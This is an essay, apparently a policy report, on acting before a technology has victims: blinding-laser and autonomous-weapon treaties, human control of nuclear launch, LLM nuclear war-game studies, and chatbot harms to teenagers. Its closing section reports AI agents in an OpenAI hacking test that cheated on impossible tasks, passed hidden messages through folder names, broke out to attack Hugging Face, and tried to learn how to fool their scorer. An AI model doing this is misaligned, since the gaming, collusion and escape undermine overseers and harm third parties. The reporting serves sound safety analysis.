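The best case for fiction is that people rarely prepare for things they can't picture. Stories can also help people notice dangers they would have missed. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants who read invented stories about medical AI identified a wider range of possible harms than those who did not. Using fiction this way is more modest than using it to frighten the public, and no particular story has to come true for it to be useful.

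A story cannot show that its events are likely, though, and unlike a laboratory demonstration it adds no evidence about what a machine can do. People who dislike its conclusion can call it science fiction or, as some viewers said of *The Day After*, propaganda. Those who like the conclusion may find the story too convincing, because added detail can make a story easier to believe while making it less likely. Yudkowsky warned of this in 2008, citing an experiment in which professional forecasters judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations to be more probable than a break in relations alone. That is impossible, since every case of the first is also a case of the second.

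The same arithmetic applies to any long scenario. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. But an unlikely story can still illustrate a much likelier danger. If a catastrophe could happen in 100 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, the total risk would be 10 per cent. Ruling out one of them would lower the total only to 9.9 per cent.

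Readers may judge the danger by the one story they know. Kokotajlo has explained that when his team published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. The title is memorable because it names a year, but if that year passes quietly, many people will think the whole warning was wrong.

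## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: seeking bans in advance

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon that had hardly any victims. In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people. Campaigners have used that ban as a model in their thirteen-year effort to get a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, but governments have not agreed to one.

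A laser needs little power to blind someone because the lens of the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it at least 100,000 times more intense. The heat kills that part of the retina, and a very short pulse can also burst blood vessels and fill the eye with blood. Doctors cannot reverse the damage. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light.

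### The Red Cross meetings

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

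The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors worked out what the weapons would do. Surgeons and psychiatrists then compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but most participants wanted a specific treaty.

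Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) draws on these meetings to answer the claim that blinding is merciful. In the wars studied, about 60 per cent of people wounded by conventional weapons recovered completely, and one casualty in ten was permanently incapacitated. Laser blindness would nearly always be permanent. Soldiers who had just lost their sight would also be easy to shoot, so lasers might add to the killing instead of replacing it. Some eye specialists said the weapons would overwhelm their small profession, as a Hiroshima-sized bomb over London would overwhelm all of Britain's burn beds.

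### In place of victims

In September 1994 the ICRC condensed the findings into an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The ICRC had no photograph of soldiers blinded by lasers, so it showed victims of an older weapon that people already thought disgraceful. The comparison was fair because the men in the picture had suffered much the same injury that lasers would cause. Inter Press Service reported at the time that soldiers had a special fear of blindness, and that lines of blinded men walking hand in hand had become part of the mythology of that war.

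Lasers had also injured some people's eyes, though not as part of a blinding campaign. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder at an Iraqi bunker saw a red flash and lost the vision in his left eye. A 19-year-old German was injured in both eyes while watching an American tank on manoeuvres from 25 metres away. One study counted 180 accidental laser eye injuries in the United States between 1964 and 1994, among scientists, plant workers, patients and others. These cases gave doctors direct evidence of the injury, and everyone else could get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes.

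The ban on blinding lasers came before any army had used purpose-built blinding weapons on any scale. Supporters often say that it came before anyone had used the weapon, which is nearly true. But an American military intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War, possibly because Iraqi troops turned tank rangefinders on people. Britain had also put a laser on warships in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots.

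### The American reversal

By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a ban, and the United States was the only country to oppose it at the preparatory talks. Its military lawyers held that blinding enemy soldiers was lawful.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a 73-pound laser for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines, advertising in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. One was a rifle-mounted device that, according to the US Army, could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks the two weapons helped the campaign by convincing indifferent governments that the danger was real.

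The Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage that followed and further approaches from the ICRC led the Pentagon to review its policy. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry supporting a ban. On 31 August the army signed a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations to ban them. The army cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October.

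Perry had found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers. One of his deputies, Jan Lodal, said many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. It is hard to tell from his remark how much of the reluctance was conscience and how much was indifference. The United States had spent an estimated $400 million on such lasers without bringing any fully into service. Guided missiles and better guns already did most of what the lasers were meant to do, and a soldier firing a laser couldn't easily tell whether it had hit anyone. Officers also worried about facing the weapon themselves. Experts at the ICRC meetings had warned that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most.

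### What Protocol IV prohibits

The ban is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add rules on particular weapons. It has four substantive articles:

- Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone.
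- Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other military lasers.
- Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate lasers, including lasers used against optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as incurable, seriously disabling loss of sight. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200.

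Armies could therefore keep the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol has no procedure for checking compliance.

The exemption for optical equipment is the most worrying gap. A laser aimed at binoculars passes through the glass and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call the blinding incidental. In Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998), arms director Stephen Goose warned that new "dazzling" lasers could be blinding weapons in disguise. The protocol took effect in July 1998, and the United Nations' undated treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), lists 109 parties.

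Negotiators settled the text of the laser ban in four half-day sessions. It helped that the conference was mainly about landmines. Public anger over mine victims had forced governments to hold it, and Sweden had insisted on leaving room for other weapons. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed the laser ban in resolutions about mines. Mines had vastly more victims than lasers, but armies relied on them, and the landmine talks broke down in Vienna. Governments had to resume them the next year.

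### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it uses sensors and a stored description of its targets to decide what to attack. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone flown by a remote pilot is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot makes those decisions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

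Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the following April, and its members took the bans on landmines, cluster bombs and blinding lasers as their models, according to Goose's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*. Members of the CCW took up the subject later in 2013. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates, urged them to start formal negotiations in 2016 and finish within a year or two.

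The CCW talks continued, but decisions there require consensus, so supporters of a ban also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 it voted 152 to four for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, and a year later it approved further consultations by 166 to three. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. That October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But these votes are not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without wanting a binding treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign's own count is 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against.

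### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the United States wanted five years to draft voluntary guidelines.

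Diplomats blamed Russia for most of the delay. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on the *Guardian*'s reporting, describes Russian stalling from the first day but adds that American delegates looked for a compromise. It lists France and Germany as opponents of a binding law, whereas WGCU lists both among the countries calling for one.

Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The experts may recommend making it binding, but nobody has promised that. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, calling the agreement a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, but Russia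 or any other member can still block the result in 2028.

### Is it still a ban in advance?

WGCU reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems to carry out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told the *Guardian* that killer robots "are already here". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* also mentions concern about autonomous capabilities in Sudan.

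These claims are partly about different things. Software that suggests targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, though an officer who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may not be deciding very much. According to one news article, public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. So there is no solid public evidence that armies routinely let machines choose which people to kill, but we cannot be confident that it has never happened. Armies already use most of the technology needed for fully autonomous killing. A treaty could still come before such killing becomes normal, but it would restrict weapons that armies are already building into their plans, as the landmine treaty did.

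Outsiders may not recognise the change when it comes. An autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one, and the people it wounds cannot testify about whether anybody approved the attack. Proof would have to come from the weapon's software and records, which the attacker controls.

### Why one ban succeeded

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginable injury | Sudden, permanent blindness | The same wounds other weapons cause |
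| Definition | One kind of device, with ordinary military lasers exempt | A broad class, defined by how people control the attack |
| Military value | Low | High, and probably growing |
| Alternatives | Guided weapons already in service | Remote control, which is slower and open to jamming |

Blindness caused by lasers matters because the ICRC could show it on the cover of a brochure. Campaigners against autonomous weapons object mainly to the lack of a human decision, which is hard to photograph. They have tried to make it vivid with the film *Slaughterbots* and the example of a soldier who raises his hands to surrender to a machine that does not recognize the gesture. But 163 states supported negotiations, so a lack of public horror does not seem to be what stopped the campaigners.

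The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons doesn't explain much either. They are certainly harder to define than blinding lasers, but the laser negotiators also argued over wording. The American delegation said "specifically designed" covered weapons with several functions, while the French took it to mean weapons made exclusively for blinding. The negotiators settled this by writing the broader meaning into the text. Government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons before the 2026 conference, and the dispute in Geneva was about whether the rules should be binding.

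Military value best explains why states have banned blinding lasers but not autonomous weapons. The United States gave up blinding lasers after concluding that it did not need them. Armies have strong reasons to want autonomous drones. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful, and a remote pilot can't control a swarm of hundreds. The 1899 ban on gas shells, like the ban on blinding lasers, concerned an injury that is easy to imagine, but it collapsed once Germany thought gas could help break the deadlock in the trenches.

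The explanation has some weaknesses. China is a major military power, yet it has supported or been open to a protocol on autonomous weapons, perhaps because it could rely on others to block one. Relations between governments are also much worse than in the 1990s. Russia spoke in favour of a laser ban in 1994, and its obstruction in 2026 may have had as much to do with its quarrel with the West as with drones. That quarrel would not explain American and Israeli opposition.

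Supporters of a ban could seek a treaty outside the CCW, as campaigners against landmines did. WGCU notes that the United States gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile despite staying out of the landmine treaty. But mine victims had been appearing in newspapers and at conferences for years before governments agreed on that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would probably start without the armies most likely to use such weapons, and with few victims who could prove that a machine had selected them as targets.

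## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions before any accident

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have said this even though they cannot agree on rules for autonomous drones. As far as the public knows, no AI system has ever caused even a false nuclear alarm, so governments made these commitments without an accident or a victim to prompt them.

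### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of people, sensors, computers and radio links that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, but they mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. The newer worry is about systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data. They could enter at several stages:

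| Stage | What an AI system could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | It reports an attack that is not happening |
| Analysis | Combine intelligence reports and estimate an enemy's intentions | Officials take a guess for a finding |
| Advice | Draft and rank possible responses | The list omits a better option |
| Targeting | Match weapons to targets and update plans | It underestimates civilian deaths |
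| Launch | Send the order without a person | An earlier error becomes an attack |

Only the last stage removes the human decision, and it is the one governments have most clearly promised to avoid. The earlier stages shape what a president believes when deciding whether to launch.

RSIS, a Singapore institute, explains that these systems would be hard to trust because they would have little real data to learn from, so one that did well in simulations might fail in a crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data without anyone noticing until the crisis. But better analysis might catch false alarms, and faster analysis could give a leader more time to think, provided the leader doesn't act sooner instead.

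### What "a human decides" leaves open

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the machine did not report it. Time pressure makes this worse, and a president might have only minutes to respond to a nuclear warning.

The bias has already contributed to deaths in conventional war. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense, but the case shows how little a human decision can add when nearly all the information comes from the machine.

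Suppose a warning system produces a false alarm with probability *f*, and the people in charge approve a launch in response to a false alarm with probability *a*. The chance of a mistaken launch is then

*f* × *a*

Human involvement removes 99 per cent of the danger if people approve one false alarm in a hundred, but only 10 per cent if they approve 90, and in either case a government could truthfully say that a human decides.

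### The commitments, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. In its Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, the United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop".

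Congress has been more cautious. In 2023 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to deny money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act of December 2024 instead states, as policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A later administration could ignore that statement more easily than a ban on spending.

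China joined on 16 November 2024, when President Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a diplomatic gain, since American officials had spent months urging China to match their commitment. But the statement covers only the decision itself, not the information used to make it.

A year later the UN General Assembly tried to go further with the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which it adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, urges nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they will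 put this into practice, and names automation bias among the dangers.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. RSIS reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan complained that the resolution did not address risks outside command systems or differences in how nuclear states manage their forces. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did.

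The objection about benefits is reasonable in itself, but the resolution asks for human control where AI is present in nuclear command, not for a ban on AI there. The vote therefore suggests that the nuclear states will promise that humans make the final decision but do not want other countries setting rules for the rest of the system. The United States was also hostile to international rules on AI in general. That autumn it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

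The NPT conference of spring 2026 made no progress either and ended without agreement. An early draft of its final document referred to human control over nuclear weapons, but negotiators dropped the reference (the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)). The later text referred more vaguely to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. In October, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)).

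American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject twice that autumn. After Xi visited the White House in September, China said in its account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, with no means of enforcement or verification.

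The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is weaker evidence of a commitment because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

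### Russia and Perimeter

Russia is among the seven states that have accepted human control in some form, but it also has the best-known system for automating part of a nuclear response. The Soviet Union put this system, Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed its leaders.

Retired Soviet officers have described how the system worked. The high command would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then check for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected these, and the links to the high command had failed, the system would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version with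 no people in the bunker.

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know how far Russia has modernised it or whether it uses AI.

Perimeter technically keeps a human in control, but the officers in the bunker would have almost no source of information except the system itself. Its purpose was defensible, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to launch quickly on an uncertain warning. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed its own automated system because new missiles were leaving its president too little time. Few experts agreed, but their argument shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might see a disadvantage in promising human control.

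### A false alarm and the cinema

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow when the early-warning computers reported one American missile and then four more. The computers rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust.

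Petrov used knowledge that the computers did not have. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in a million and the chance of a false alarm was one in ten thousand. Even if the system never missed a real attack, about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. The real chance of an attack was higher, because relations between the two countries were very bad that month.

Petrov's story is the closest thing this subject has to survivor testimony, and he told it many times before he died in 2017. It supports having someone who can doubt the machine, but it gives little reason to assume that any human would. Petrov believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. One success also doesn't show that people generally judge warnings better than software does.

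Fiction has mostly imagined a simpler danger, a computer in control of the weapons, as in *WarGames* and *The Terminator* (1984). In *WarGames*, released a few months before Petrov's false alarm, the American military hands its missiles over to a computer, which nearly starts a war because it cannot tell a game from reality. President Reagan saw the film and asked his top general whether someone could really break into military computers. The answer was yes, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. This is better evidence of a film influencing policy than anything that followed *The Day After*, though the directive was about hackers, not machines launching missiles. Stories like these warn against automating the launch, which governments have little wish to do anyway. *A House of Dynamite* is closer to the more likely problem, because its president has to decide within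 minutes on incomplete information.

### War games played by language models

No accident has happened, so researchers have started to simulate the decisions that might lead to one. They put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the position of national leaders or their advisers. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models led rival nuclear powers through crises lasting many turns. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice questions written by experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a game against an enemy that could not retaliate.

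| Study | Size | Rate of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical weapons in 64% of games for GPT-5.2, 79% for Gemini 3 Flash and 86% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Jensen and colleagues | 380,560 answers, including questions on arms control and proliferation | Under 2% of answers about escalation, for every model |
| Touchent | 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language | From 0 to 100%, depending on the combination |

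Payne's results are the most alarming, but they are easy to misread. In 95 per cent of his games both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, but this is not the rate at which they used nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme than the player had intended. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

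The gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a nuclear weapon in about 28 per cent of such games. The large difference that remains probably comes from the design. Payne's models played leaders in an escalating contest that somebody had to win, while the multiple-choice questions each described a separate situation.

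Jensen and colleagues found that models threatened nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent of answers about escalation, much more often than they chose it. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. Most presidents would worry about an adviser this inconsistent, but a president who asked only once would not notice the problem.

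In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs of a scenario where the adviser's side was already winning. In a separate test with an English prompt, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the bombings may be responsible. Models learn from such texts, and Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, that marks people (the hibakusha), pianos, streetcars and trees as exposed to the bomb.

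If that is right, survivors' testimony has influenced AI models, which nobody had in mind when the survivors gave it. But the evidence is weak. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the hibakusha did not appear in any model's reasoning, and French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero in the same scenario. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

None of these studies shows what would happen in a real command centre. They tested public, general-purpose models, not military systems, and AI companies have since released newer ones. Touchent presented the decision as a board game and did not mention civilians, partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether a model is more or less warlike than an official. Most importantly, no human adviser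 or president took part, so the studies cannot measure automation bias, which is the main danger if people keep the final decision.

The simulations did not produce the commitments either, since the American, British and French promises came in 2022 and all three studies appeared after the Biden–Xi statement. The studies may be more useful for deciding what the promises should cover. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

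### Why this agreement came easily

Leaders give up very little when they promise to keep the nuclear decision for themselves, because few would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without their approval. Most armed forces had little interest in fully automatic launch, as with blinding lasers. The argument for Perimeter shows that some leaders would give up something by making this promise, but in the governments that made statements in 2022, presidents or prime ministers already controlled the weapons.

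The promises are also almost impossible to verify. An inspector might confirm that two officers must turn keys, but could not measure how much those officers rely on a screen. Software can change overnight, and a government that let a rival examine its command system would show that rival what to attack. A country could run exercises with false warnings and publish how often its officers rejected them. That would be more informative than another declaration, though the results might help an enemy.

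The most serious limitation of this rule as a precedent for wider AI risk is that its force comes from older rules. Nobody had to persuade Biden or Xi that a mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe. Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do, and decades of non-use had made the decision to launch uniquely grave. Britain and France even described human control as their "long-standing policy". These governments were applying an existing rule to a new technology, which is much easier than creating a rule for a danger that people have never seen.

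The treatment of conventional weapons supports this view. The United States and Russia both say that humans must control nuclear use, but they opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in September 2026 the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. But conventional autonomous weapons are far more useful in battle, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the nuclear taboo and how much to military value.

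The understanding that Bessent described would be a better test, because it applies to major military actions of any kind. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The two governments would first have to agree on which actions count as major. They never needed to do this for nuclear weapons, because everyone already treats any use of them as major.

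## AI harms so far: bereaved families, and incidents in which nobody was hurt

On 16 September 2025 three parents told a US Senate subcommittee what had happened to their sons after long use of AI chatbots. Matthew Raine's son Adam had killed himself that April, aged 16, and Megan Garcia's son Sewell had killed himself at 14. A mother who testified as "Jane Doe" said her son had started to injure himself. Like the hibakusha, these parents could tell lawmakers in person about the harm.

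The incident that came closest to the catastrophe AI researchers fear injured nobody, so it has no such witnesses. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into another company's computers.

### What the parents could prove

After Adam died, his parents looked through his phone and found long conversations in which he had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, according to the American station The Public's Radio. Like Sumiteru Taniguchi, who had his photograph, they had a record to support their account. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) told the senators that the chatbot had "spent months coaching him towards suicide".

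OpenAI disputes this. In November 2025 it told a Californian court that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts went back years. The conversations can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether Adam would have lived without it, because suicide usually has several causes. The dispute resembles the one over Aikichi Kuboyama, the *Lucky Dragon*'s radio operator, whose doctors disagreed about what killed him. Garcia's lawsuit did not resolve the question either, because the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence.

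The parents' complaint about the companies is easier to check than their account of the deaths. Jane Doe said the app store had advertised Character.AI as "fun and safe" for children of 12 and over, according to *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk* reports that Garcia told the senators the company's goal "was to win a race for profit". A court or a Senate committee can demand internal documents that could support or refute that accusation.

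### Which laws the testimony explains

The Senate hearing came too late to have caused most of the laws that people associate with it:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Senators introduce the Take It Down Act, against sexual images published without consent |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI |
| January 2025 | A Californian senator introduces SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots |
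| May 2025 | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 11 September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 243 |
| 16 September 2025 | The parents testify in the US Senate |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 243 |

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. Garcia had campaigned for the bill in California, so her testimony probably helped it, but her lawsuit had already brought the case to national attention.

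On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many chatbots away from children altogether. He said it might amount to a ban on their use by minors. The deaths were an equally good argument for both bills, so sympathy cannot explain why he signed SB 243, which required much less of the companies, and vetoed the other.

The Senate testimony had a clearer effect on the investigation that followed. Two days after the hearing, its chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, demanded documents from five companies. His letters cited the parents' accounts, according to his office (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In October he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

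Companies also changed their products. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages, and in October Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But lawsuits also gave companies a reason to make changes, regardless of the testimony. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the parents of a 13-year-old sued Character.AI on the same day as the hearing.

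### Deepfakes and the 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act is a better example of testimony shaping a rule. In 2023 a Texas schoolboy used AI to make fake nude pictures of several classmates, including Elliston Berry, who was 14. Snapchat took almost nine months to remove them, and did so only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Berry and her mother told this story publicly, and Cruz introduced the bill. The act makes it a crime to publish such images, whether real or made with AI, and addresses the delay Berry described by requiring platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

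She had help from Melania Trump, who campaigned for the bill, and from large platforms, which supported it. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to two. Civil liberties groups warned that people would misuse the deadline to remove lawful material, but few politicians wanted to vote against the victims.

Victims of deepfakes cannot use pictures as Taniguchi did, because showing the image harms them again. Berry had to persuade people with her account alone. This did not weaken her case, since most listeners could imagine the humiliation without seeing the image.

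An EU ban on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented, and on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, has applied since 2 December 2026. It followed an outcry in January 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The National Law Review reported that the same law postponed the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. People who lose a job because of a faulty system may never find out that it was the cause, so they are much less likely to testify than people whose photographs were altered.

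### What OpenAI's agents did

The July incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. To measure what the models could do, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products.

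Some tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared service for downloading software by creating folders whose names contained the text.

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

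Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They carried out most of the attack to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

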